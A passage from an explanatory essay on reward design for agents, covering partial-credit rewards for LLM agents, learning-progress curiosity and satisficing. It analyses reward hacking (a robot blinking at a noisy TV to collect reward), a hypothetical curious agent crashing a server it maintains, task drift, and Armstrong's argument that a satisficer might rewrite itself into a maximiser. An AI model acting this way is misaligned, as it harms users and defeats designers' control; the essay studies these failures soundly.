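Subtracting p₁(1 + λ) from both sides and dividing by 1 + λ gives

p₂ − p₁ < (1 − p₁) × λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25, the last fraction is 0.2, so the gap in pass rates must be under 20 percentage points, or under 18 if the first policy passes 10% of the time. A policy that never passes but always comes close can therefore beat one that passes 19% of the time.

The fraction λ/(1 + λ) is the value of an almost finished rollout relative to a finished one. Here the almost finished rollout earns 0.25 and the finished one earns 1.25, so the first is worth a fifth of the second. The reversals follow from that valuation, so a designer who agrees with it should accept them. A designer who thinks almost finished work is worthless should want a smaller λ. At λ = 0.01, the gap can't exceed one percentage point.

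Other rewards place a much higher value on partial progress. If the reference solution has 20 points, the reward that Fu and colleagues use gives 95% of full credit to a solution that reaches every point except the answer. A model that always stopped there would earn more on average than one that found the answer 90% of the time and made no progress otherwise. Lacerda and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the chance of finishing above progress, but they can compute that chance from a model of the building. Group-relative training has only the rewards of a few rollouts from which to estimate it.

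### Results on long computing tasks

Hu and colleagues tested their 27-billion-parameter model on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with five attempts at each. Training raised the pass rate across all attempts from 12% to 16% and the number of tasks solved at least once from three to five. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models, also solved five tasks, but solved each one on every attempt.

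On two sets of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the same model's pass rate rose from 9% to 14% on one and from 4% to 10% on the other. A much larger model improved from 20% to 27% and from 29% to 37%, mostly because it became more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

These gains reflect both the new training tasks and the new reward. To separate the two effects, Hu's team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, rewarding it only for passing. Its average graded score, which includes partial credit, stayed at 0.25. Training with the progress reward raised the score to 0.29. The model trained with the progress reward solved two of the 18 tasks at least once, and the model rewarded only for passing solved one.

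A difference of one task is weak evidence, especially as the training recipe lists only one random seed. The higher graded score is also less impressive than it looks, because training rewarded partial completion, which is what that score measures. The progress reward more clearly reduced computing time, from 16.7 GPU-hours per training step to 9.0, presumably in large part because the program threw away fewer groups.

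Ma and colleagues ran a larger test in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and office apps. In one example, the user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the others. Code checks whether the agent has done each part, and progress is the share of checks that pass. The reward is half the final progress, plus 1 if the agent succeeds. The team trained models of three sizes, three times each, and tested them on 168 tasks with familiar apps and 417 tasks that included new apps. These are the average success rates, in percent.

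| Reward | 4B, familiar | 9B, familiar | 35B, familiar | 4B, new | 9B, new | 35B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Success plus final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| The same, credited turn by turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

Adding final progress to each rollout's reward changed the success rate by between −1.7 and +2.0 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Also crediting each turn with the progress made from then on produced consistent gains. With this change, a turn that moves the alarm gets more credit than the turn after it, while a turn that only reads the list of alarms gets no more than the turn after it.

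So partial credit for a whole rollout may help little when the agent often succeeds. The agents in AppWorld ended up passing about half to four-fifths of their tasks, so groups in which every rollout failed were probably much less common than in Hu's environments. We can't tell from these results how much rewarding final progress would help on tasks the agent almost never completes, where the argument for it is strongest.

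Partial credit can make a far larger difference in simple worlds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. With a reward only at the goal, 2.3% of attempts succeeded. With extra rewards that a language model wrote and then revised after short trial runs, 97.6% succeeded. Such rewards often include a one-time bonus for a milestone, such as picking up the key. The agent can't collect this bonus repeatedly, but Wang's team point out that the bonus can still change which runs the reward favours.

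### How partial credit can hold an agent back

If an agent can sometimes succeed completely, rewarding it for partial success may make complete success less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. In the simplest case it analyses, training raises the model's preference for an output at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

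Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 0.1% of the time, a half-right answer 10% of the time and a useless one otherwise. If half-right answers earn 0.5, the average reward is 0.051. The preference for the half-right answer grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.449, or about 0.045, and the preference for the correct one at 0.001 × 0.949, or about 0.001. The half-right answer soon crowds out the correct one. Shang's team prove that if the correct answer starts out rare enough, the delay in learning it can be arbitrarily long. If half-right answers earn nothing, their reward is slightly below average, and only the preference for the correct answer grows.

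They also tested this on a small language model. Each prompt included two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model was much better at one constraint to begin with, the half-credit version sometimes taught it only that one, while the all-or-nothing version taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both versions tended to work. In some cases, the half-credit version taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing version failed.

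The all-or-nothing reward works only if the model sometimes gets everything right during training. At a success rate of 0.1%, over 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. If complete success is impossible, partial credit can't distract the agent from it. The designer of an agent assigned to prove an open conjecture has to choose a reward without knowing whether the agent can succeed. Credit for easy lemmas might be the only useful signal, or it might teach the agent to keep proving easy lemmas when it could have found a full proof.

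### Rewarding a step for the chance of success it adds

Earlier work measured progress by whether a step makes eventual success more likely. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to mathematical reasoning. At the time, automatic feedback on individual steps had improved results by only 1–2% over feedback on final answers. The researchers estimated how often a model, called the prover, would reach the right answer from the partial solution before and after each step, and used the change in that success rate as the step's reward.

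Using the model in training as the prover adds nothing, because a standard learning algorithm already credits each step with the change in the model's own chance of success. The update is therefore the same as with a reward for correct answers alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step. If the model only restates the question, such a prover is as likely to succeed afterwards as before.

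Setlur's team got better results with provers in between, such as one that makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. If a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2, the success rate of a prover with K = 4 rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the reward is about 0.25, larger than the model's own gain of 0.1. With K = 32, the rate rises only from 0.97 to nearly 1, and the reward is about 0.03. Weaker provers sometimes worked best. In a search experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

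On Google's Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning with these rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as with rewards for final answers alone, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. Using the rewards to guide a search for solutions raised accuracy by more than 8%. These results were among the first to show that feedback on each step could help this much, though stronger models have long since surpassed them.

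Both methods reward progress, but the potential that Hu and colleagues use measures how much of the work is done, while Setlur and colleagues measure whether the work makes success more likely. Over a whole attempt, the changes in the prover's chance of success add up to the final result, 1 or 0, minus the chance at the start, so a failed attempt keeps no net credit for good steps along the way. Training can still reinforce those steps, because it credits each one for its own change. But on the locked staircase, no prover can get through the door, so every step leaves the chance of success at zero and earns nothing.

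### When half a result is worth half

A reward for partial completion has to reflect how useful the unfinished work would be. Half a survey of a scientific field can be useful to a reader who needs the half it covers, whereas a half-built bridge is useless for crossing the river.

For the survey, the reward could be the share completed. *Long-MDR* (2026) comes close to this when training agents to research questions on the web. A language model grades each final answer from 0 to 1, since answers are often lists or contain several facts that the agent can find separately. Someone who asked for ten facts and got five can use the five. With such a goal, it is right to prefer an agent that almost finishes most of the time over one that finishes more often but otherwise does nothing.

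A strict reward for finishing suits the bridge better, unless someone else will continue the work. Then half a bridge is worth roughly the labour and materials it saves the next crew, less the cost of checking it. One agent built a complete database but never submitted it. Under the strict checker this counted as a failure, though a person who found the files could have submitted them in a moment. Under the formula that Hu and colleagues use, half-finished work earns 0.125 and finished work earns 1.25. Those rewards seem to fit a bridge with some salvage value better than a survey. However, Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.25 in every run, without tuning it or deriving it from what unfinished databases are worth.

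Unfinished work can also be worse than none. A company that has moved half its records to a new system may be unable to use either system, and a database with wrong totals may mislead whoever relies on it. A potential that starts at 0 and never goes negative can't represent this, so an agent that has made no progress loses no reward if it leaves things worse than it found them.

Good training results don't show how much partial work is worth. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of progress rewards in robotics, points out that a reward may improve a policy without faithfully representing progress. A designer who cares only about finished bridges might still reward half-built ones during training if that produced more finished bridges. Most of the experiments above test partial rewards as a means to completion, since they count complete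 successes.

Those experiments also require knowing in advance what success looks like. Hu and colleagues start from the answer and admit a task only if two independently written programs solve it in the same way. Nobody had such an answer for the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2016. A designer could have rewarded an agent for proving it for special classes of polyhedra, and those results would have remained true when the general conjecture turned out to be false. A nearly complete proof of the general conjecture might have looked like more progress, but the missing step would have been impossible.

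## Progress in learning as the goal: intrinsic motivation

Rewarding partial completion works only if the designer knows in advance what completion would look like. But an agent trying to understand a field is supposed to find out things its designer doesn't know.

A designer can tell whether an agent is improving without knowing how close it is to its goal or where its learning will lead. If the agent predicts the result of each action, a program can compare the predictions with what happens. When the errors shrink, the agent is learning. Intrinsic motivation is reward that an agent generates from its own learning or surprise instead of from a task.

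For a goal with no upper limit, a reward for progress in learning comes close to being the goal itself. An agent that understands a field better should be better at predicting what happens in it, and it can keep earning reward as long as there is something left to learn. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give a practical argument for using such a reward in robots. A robot that learns throughout its life should end up able to do thousands of tasks. Without a reward for learning itself, someone would have to write a reward for each task, along with easier versions to practise on, and people often guess wrong about which version a robot will find easier. Infants learn without such preparation. They often prefer keys and magazines to the toys adults pick for them, and the skills they gain turn out to be useful for tasks nobody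 had foreseen.

An agent rewarded for learning also gets reward for discovering that a door is locked. Suppose the staircase climber has to learn the result of each move on each step separately, and gets reward when its predictions improve. It has a reason to climb, because the higher steps have moves it hasn't tried. On step 9 it learns that "up" leads nowhere, and it gets as much reward for that as for any other discovery. Rewards for reaching the top or for partial completion would give it nothing for this discovery.

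### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a very general version of the idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). His agent stores everything it has observed and done, and a learning program searches for shorter ways to encode that record. The agent's reward for each improvement is the number of bits saved. Any regularity can save bits, because the agent can store a rule and its exceptions instead of the raw data. Newton's law of gravity, for example, can be written as a short piece of code that compresses the record of every falling apple. General relativity saved more bits by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions.

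Suppose the agent's record consists of 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1, which take up 1,000 bits when stored individually. Once the agent notices the pattern, it can replace them with a program of perhaps 50 bits that prints them, and it earns a one-time reward of 950 for the bits saved. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a much shorter program, so the agent earns almost nothing from it.

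Schmidhuber applies this to an agent that always sits in the dark and to one that watches a screen of white noise. He considers both situations boring, because the agent in the dark soon can't shorten its record any further and the agent watching noise can't shorten its record at all. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. Interest is therefore the rate of change of beauty, or the steepness of the learning curve. If the agent earned reward for short descriptions or accurate predictions themselves, the dark room would be ideal. A later section describes language-model agents with a similar preference for predictable situations.

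No general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, so the agent earns reward only for regularities that its own learning program can find. Most practical systems track how fast the agent's prediction errors fall instead of counting bits.

### The noisy-TV problem

Rewarding prediction errors would be simpler than rewarding progress in reducing them. An agent that seeks out surprises should end up where it has most to learn, and this works well if everything around it is learnable. But Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, ask what such a robot would do in a room with a television that shows only "snow". The robot would stare at it for hours because the snow would keep producing large prediction errors. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem.

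An agent's prediction error can include both error from its own ignorance, which shrinks with experience, and error from randomness in the world, which never goes away. A reward for surprise is based on both, while a reward for learning is based only on the reduction in the first.

In this example, an agent visits three things six times each. For each thing, the reward for surprise is the agent's average error over the last three visits. The reward for learning is how much the average error fell from the first three visits to the last three.

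| Source | Errors, visits 1–3 | Errors, visits 4–6 | Reward for surprise | Reward for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy it is learning to use | 9, 8, 7 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Light switch it has mastered | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy TV | 10, 12, 8 | 11, 9, 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent that seeks surprise picks the TV, and after a thousand visits the TV will still be worth about 10. The agent that seeks learning picks the toy. If the agent's errors on the next three visits are all 1, it earns another 3. After that the toy is worth nothing, like the light switch, and the agent has to look for something else.

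Between the second and third visits, the TV's error fell from 12 to 8, so an agent that compared single visits instead of averages would have seen as much progress there as on the toy. Over many visits, the falls and rises cancel out, as long as the agent counts the rises as negative progress.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measures how much a noisy TV in one room of a grid world distracts agents. An agent with RND, a common reward for novelty, spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent with a goal-directed method. It also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36%, but the TV had added many of those states. Adding the TV lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11% and the other agent's by about 8%, so in this case the RND agent wasted much more time but did only slightly more harm to its performance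 on the task.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

A reward for falling prediction errors can also go wrong. Suppose the robot compares its latest errors with those from a moment ago, whatever it was doing then. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that it could stand in front of the TV and open and close its eyes. Its errors are large while its eyes are open and fall when it closes them, because black is easy to predict. That fall counts as progress, so the robot can repeat this forever and be rewarded without learning anything.

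Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only between similar situations. It works as follows.

1. The robot stores an example after every action: what its sensors read before, what it did, and what they read afterwards. At first, all the examples belong to one region.
2. When a region has too many examples (more than 50 in the 2004 version), the program splits it in two. It chooses a sensor reading or motor setting, and a cut-off value for it, so that the outcomes within each half are as similar as possible.
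3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's examples. In the experiments, it finds the most similar past example and predicts the same outcome.
4. After each action, the program adds the prediction error to the region's list. It typically averages about 25 recent errors and compares the result with the same average 15 visits earlier. The fall is the region's learning progress.
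5. To choose its next action, the robot considers a number of candidates and works out which region each belongs to. It picks the one whose region has the steepest recent fall in error. Some of the time it acts at random, which gives the other regions a chance to show progress.

Under this scheme, when the robot's eyes are closed, it compares its errors only with earlier errors from similar situations. Those errors were also low, so it has made no progress.

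Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that drove around a room and made sounds at a toy. One range of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was always close to zero and easy to predict. Another range made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds, a relationship that was harder to learn. A third made the toy move at random. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the easy sounds, then moved on to the harder ones. It rarely made the sounds that moved the toy at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder relationship about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random.

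### The Playground Experiment

The team then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, bite and bash, and five numbers controlled the direction and force of these movements. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It took one action about every second. At the start it had no information that biting works only on something in front of its mouth, or that it could detect a swinging toy only when facing it.

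In the run that Oudeyer's team describe in most detail, the robot began with random actions and then mostly looked around. Next it spent a period biting in all directions, usually at nothing, and another bashing without looking at the toy. It then looked around the edges of one object, where small head movements made the object appear and disappear. After that it turned to the biteable toy and bit it repeatedly. Finally, it faced the other toy and bashed it.

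A run with the real robot took many hours, so the researchers built a simulation from several thousand of its recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot had a period of repeated successful biting in every run and a period of repeated successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of runs it went through the whole sequence, looking around first and trying each action in the wrong places before using it on the right toy.

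Nobody had rewarded the robot for biting or bashing anything, so this is good evidence that a reward for learning can produce skills without a task. But the designers still strongly influenced which skills it learned. They supplied the biting and bashing movements, and sensors that happened to register success at both. The activities also usually appeared in order of how many settings the robot had to control, which was two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of a language-model agent, makes the related point that, across the field, even agents with no fixed task rely on a signal that an engineer chose to define what counts as progress.

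### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, adapted the idea to agents that see images, with a second neural network in place of the regions and lists of errors. The first network predicts the agent's next observation from its current one and its action, and the program retrains it at regular intervals. The second network learns how large the first one's error tended to be, in a given situation, before its latest update. The reward is

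(expected log error before the update) − (actual log error after it)

Because of the logarithm, halving the error gives a reward of about 0.69, whether the error falls from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1. In front of a noisy TV, the second network learns to predict a large error, and the actual error is just as large, so the reward averages zero.

The program could avoid needing a second network by saving the old version of the first and running it on the new observation. But Hou's team prove that comparison with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. If the reward uses the expected error instead, then under simplifying assumptions about the noise, it is zero only when the model has learned nothing, and it is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gained.

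Researchers compared a method called Learning Progress Monitoring with several other curiosity rewards. In the simplest test, one image of a handwritten digit always led to the same image, and another led to a random digit. The reward from Learning Progress Monitoring fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to subtract the noise took about 400 steps, and a method that rewards unfamiliar observations kept favouring the random digits.

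Agents explored a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. Agents with the learning reward visited 1,434 places on average when one wall showed flickering pixels, and 1,340 when they saw a random photograph whenever they stood idle. Both were the best results of any method. Without noise, the method that rewards unfamiliar observations did best, with 1,276 places. The learning reward was practically tied with it at about 1,269, a figure implied by the average that Hou's team report across the three mazes.

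The drawback of robustness was clearer in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car in a valley. The agent could also choose an action that replaced its observations with random numbers. The figures are the average share of possible states each agent visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
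| Error in predicting what the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress beat disagreement in the noisy version, but this is weak evidence that it works better, because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 points. The lead of learning progress over the plain error reward is too large to be luck.

When Hou and colleagues added the learning reward to the score in Atari games, agents using it got the best results in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered their score in Space Invaders by 3.9%, while the method that did best without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, agents with the learning reward made real progress within 20 million steps, compared with 40 to 50 million for RND. The reward faded as the agents ran out of new things to see, then jumped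 around 20 million steps when they entered a part of the game they hadn't visited.

### Agents that choose their own goals

These agents choose one action after another, but a language-model agent can also set itself a goal in words, practise it, and then choose the next goal. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent to choose its goals by expected learning progress.

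The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text world in which the agent can pick up objects and combine them. The agent uses water to grow plants, plants to raise herbivores, and herbivores to raise carnivores. Each goal pairs an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of available objects, which may or may not include water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible with the available objects, and the agent had to discover which ones. Another 16% only required picking up an object, and 0.1%, or about 25 goals, required raising a carnivore.

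The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters. A separately trained copy of the model estimated the agent's chance of success on every goal, and the program kept older versions of this copy. The learning progress on a goal g was

|estimated success now − estimated success earlier|

and the agent chose goals in proportion to it, except when it picked one at random. The share of random choices fell from 100% at the start to 20%.

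Each goal's score is the absolute change in the agent's success rate. If the agent has practised growing carrots and its success rate has risen from 20% to 50%, that goal gets a score of 0.3. Goals it has mastered and goals it always fails get 0. Because the estimator is a language model, it can apply what it learns about carrots to potatoes, which the agent may never have tried. A fall from 50% to 20% also gets 0.3, so the agent goes back to a skill it is forgetting. But rises and falls caused by chance don't cancel out, so the method needs smooth estimates to limit the effect of noise.

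Gaven's team trained the agent eight times with each of four ways of choosing goals, for 500,000 episodes each time. With MAGELLAN, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of goal. Agents that chose goals at random, or tracked progress on each goal separately, never did. On goals the agent had not trained on, MAGELLAN's estimates of the success rate were off by 0.11 on average. Separate tracking, which assumes a success rate of 0 for any new goal, was off by 0.53.

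An agent that tracked progress by groups of goals learned even faster than MAGELLAN, because experts had sorted its goals into five groups and put all the impossible ones in a single group. When it chose at random, it picked from those five groups, while MAGELLAN picked from 25,000 individual goals, of which one in a thousand involved a carnivore. If 20% of choices were random, 500,000 episodes would include only about 100 random attempts at raising a carnivore for MAGELLAN, compared with 20,000 for the agent with expert groups.

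This points to a limit of learning progress as a guide. An agent that has always failed at a goal has made no measurable progress on it, whether the goal is impossible or just very hard. In Little-Zoo, easier goals prepared the agent for the harder ones, which it then reached through random attempts. In 2016, an agent working on conjectures would have scored zero both for proving the sunflower conjecture, which OpenAI proved in November 2026, and for proving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved at the same time.

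In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) approach goals of this kind with two copies of a language model. A teacher copy writes practice problems for a student copy and earns reward when the student improves on a small set of hard problems. These come from the hardest parts of mathematics benchmarks, where the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. The researchers, rather than the teacher, chose this target, which keeps the teacher from drifting toward whatever is easiest to learn.

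A simpler approach is to look for goals of medium difficulty. The robot agent in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) invents its own tasks and favours new ones at which it expects to succeed about half the time. It can often learn most from such tasks, but a 50% success rate doesn't guarantee learning progress. For example, a robot that tries to make a coin land heads will keep succeeding half the time without getting better at it. The preference for new tasks should eventually lead the robot to try other tasks.

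Language models don't seem to choose goals by learning progress unless someone designs them to. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six. The 175 people who had played the game gradually explored and learned different potions, without extra pay for doing so. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did poorly throughout. Asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. Repeating a recipe is a good way to succeed on every turn, so the models may have been aiming for success while the people were trying to learn.

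### What the agent stops caring about

An agent rewarded only for learning values changes in its own knowledge or skill. If its job is to understand a field, it has no reason to record its findings for anyone else or to stay in that field. It avoids the noisy TV, which nobody can learn to predict, but it may still pursue things that are easy to learn and not worth knowing. For example, an agent assigned to study malaria might switch to chess openings because it makes faster progress on them.

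Rewarding progress in learning works worst for upkeep goals. Suppose an agent has learned to repair every fault that a computer system develops. Each repair now goes exactly as the agent predicted, so it gets no reward for making one. It finds a smoothly running system as boring as the dark room. On the staircase, once the climber that went up to step 9 to find out about the door has done so, it has no reason to stay there and would be just as satisfied on step 0.

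MAGELLAN helps a little by using the absolute value of learning progress, so an agent that loses a skill will start practising it again. But the skill has to decline first, and the agent responds to the decline whether or not anyone needs the skill.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone proposes to use such a reward alone. Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside. He wants designers to build curiosity in because it is so often useful that an agent shouldn't have to spend time discovering its value. Oudeyer's team suggest a weighted sum of the two kinds of reward, and Hou's team use one:

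total reward = task reward + β × learning reward

An agent with this reward will give up as much as β units of task reward for one unit of learning reward. Suppose an agent earns a task reward of 1 for every hour that a server works, and it could crash the server to see how it fails. The crash would stop the server for five hours and teach the agent enough to earn a learning reward of 20. If β is 0.1, the agent would gain 2 from learning and lose 5 from the task, so it leaves the server alone. If β is 0.3, it would gain 6 from learning, so it crashes the server.

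The crash might benefit the server overall if what the agent learns prevents more than five hours of later failures. But an ideal agent would then cause the crash for the task reward alone, so the learning reward changes its behavior only when gaining the knowledge sets the task back more than it helps. Real agents can't foresee what most knowledge will be worth, and for them the learning reward roughly accounts for benefits they would otherwise miss. Schmidhuber's argument depends on those benefits usually outweighing the harm, and he explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity could "kill the cat".

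Once the agent has nothing left to learn, the sum reduces to the task reward. This works in the server example, because the agent keeps making repairs after it stops learning from them. It doesn't help on the locked staircase if the task reward comes only at the top. The climber goes up to investigate, learns that it can't get through, and is then as indifferent between the steps as it was with no learning reward.

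MAGELLAN uses learning progress to choose which goal the agent practises, but within each attempt it rewards the agent only for success, so the agent has no reason to spoil an attempt to learn more from it. Someone still has to supply the goals and a test for whether the agent has reached them.

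## Aiming for good enough: satisficing agents

Even when a goal has no upper limit, a designer can define success by picking a level and counting anything at or above it as enough. An agent may need such a threshold because it is too weak to find the best option. But some problems have no best option, and on those even an agent with unlimited computing power needs some rule for when to stop.

### Problems with no best option

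Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time t gives t units of reward, without discounting. Pressing at time 10 gives 10 units, but waiting until time 11 would give 11, and the same is true at every later time. No pressing time maximizes the reward, so an agent that always prefers the better prospect waits forever and gets nothing. This can happen even when the reward is bounded. If pressing at time t gives 1 − (1/2)^t, the agent can never get more than 1, but waiting longer would still always give more.

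Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a similar case that the philosopher John Pollock invented in 1983. Ordinary wine has a best time to drink it, because it improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, so whenever you open the bottle, you would have done better to wait. A survey of a scientific field is like this if its author can always improve it by reading one more paper, but nobody can use the survey until the author stops.

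Discounting sometimes gets the agent to press the button. With γ = 0.9, pressing at time t is worth t × 0.9^t, which peaks at about 3.5 when t is 9 or 10. But the designer's choice of discount factor then determines when the agent presses, and with γ = 0.99 it would wait until about time 100. If the payment instead grows by 20% per step, its discounted value still grows by 8% per step at γ = 0.9, and the agent never presses.

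Chance can produce the same trap. An agent starts with 1 unit and may flip a fair coin as often as it likes. Heads triples its winnings, and tails ends the game and leaves it with nothing. Each flip multiplies the expected winnings by 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected winnings always flips again. After ten flips, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049 units and otherwise has nothing. If it never stops, it is certain to lose everything eventually.

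A threshold solves these problems. If 100 units is enough, the agent can wait until time 100 and press the button. It also needs a rule to take the first acceptable option. Otherwise it could reason at time 100 that pressing at 101 would be acceptable too, and keep putting it off. (A later section discusses agents that put a task off because a successor will do it.)

The threshold of 100 is arbitrary, and an agent with a threshold of 101 would get more. But any rule that ever presses the button has this defect, since a rule that presses one step later always does better.

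### Simon's satisficing

The idea of choosing by a threshold goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Economists commonly assumed that people know all their options and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that anyone does this in complicated situations. He proposed that people classify outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one. He later named this *satisficing*.

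One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who will accept $15,000 or more. The offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon uses this to answer the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, since a seller in that position never gets to choose between the two.

Simon's other example is chess, where the next eight moves by each player in the middle of a game can be played in about 10^24 ways. He tried looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, and in each of two games he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. A player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking whether another move would also force one.

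### Settling for less and having enough

Simon's agents settle because they lack information and computing power. Philosophers have asked whether settling could make sense without those limits. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, considers someone who knows all the options and how they rank but still takes less than the best. He distinguishes people who want as much as they can get but settle because something else matters too, such as another person's rights, from people who only ever wanted a certain amount and stop because they have it. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for the second group.

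On this view, the agent in the button and wine examples wants as much as possible and settles only because there is no maximum, so the examples are not arguments for satisficing. Tucker finds no good argument in the literature that it is ever right to stop just because one has enough.

Tucker also finds the main objections weak. Critics say that if one option is better than another, there is a reason to choose it, and only a competing reason could justify choosing the worse one. Tucker accepts that there is a reason but argues that a reason can make a choice acceptable without making it compulsory. Someone with 9 million units of well-being may have a reason of this kind to take one more. He doesn't prove that such reasons exist, but he shows that the critics have assumed without argument that they don't. *We Are Optimizers* takes the critics' side and argues that settling makes sense as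 part of doing the best one can overall, for instance when a house seller stops looking to save time for something else.

An agent's motive for stopping affects what it does when its circumstances change. Suppose two agents each stop after surveying 100 papers. The first wants the best possible survey and has run out of budget. It will continue if it can get more money, so it has a reason to seek more. The second wants only to survey 100 papers, so it has no use for a larger budget. If the designer needs only 100 papers surveyed, the second goal describes the task more accurately.

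### Three formulas for "enough"

A formula for "enough" has to cover uncertain outcomes. Decision theorists use *utility* for a number that measures how good an outcome is, and *expected utility* for its average over everything that might happen. In Armstrong (2011), *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a blog post that started a long discussion, the utility is the number of paperclips an agent makes, and 9 is enough. A designer could write this in three ways:

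- *A cap on utility.* The agent maximises the average of min(U, 9), so paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing.
- *A threshold on expected utility.* The agent accepts any option for which the average of U is at least 9.
- *A target range.* The agent accepts any option for which the average of U is between two limits, here 9 and 11.

They disagree about some simple options.

| Option | Average U | Average of min(U, 9) | Threshold | Range |
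|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | accept | accept |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | accept | accept |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million, otherwise none | 10 | 0.000009 | accept | accept |
| A million paperclips for certain | 1,000,000 | 9 | accept | reject |

The cap is the only formula that rules out the wild gamble, which almost always produces nothing. But an agent with a cap is indifferent between making 9 paperclips and making a million, and it is still a maximiser. If each paperclip has a 1% chance of being faulty, an agent that makes nine will get 8.91 good ones on average. If it makes a tenth as a spare, its average, capped at 9, rises to 8.996, and an eleventh raises it to 8.9998. Each spare brings the average closer to 9 without reaching it, so the agent never has a reason to stop unless making more paperclips has some downside. Armstrong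 gives the example of an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has.

An agent with a threshold on expected utility can stop as soon as its prospects are good enough. It doesn't need spares, but it may choose the gamble. The target range excludes the million paperclips but not the gamble, because the range limits only the average.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

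Armstrong's post is about satisficers whose threshold is on expected utility. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so replacing a satisficer with a maximiser never lowers expected utility. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program and has found a complicated plan for reaching its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to the maximiser. If rewriting is easy, this is the simpler way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very good way to forbid them from becoming maximisers.

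Several readers objected that a satisficer whose prospects are already good enough doesn't need to rewrite itself, and that one whose prospects aren't could make the same decisions as a maximiser without doing so. A commenter, BruceyB, replied with a case in which the agent can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10.

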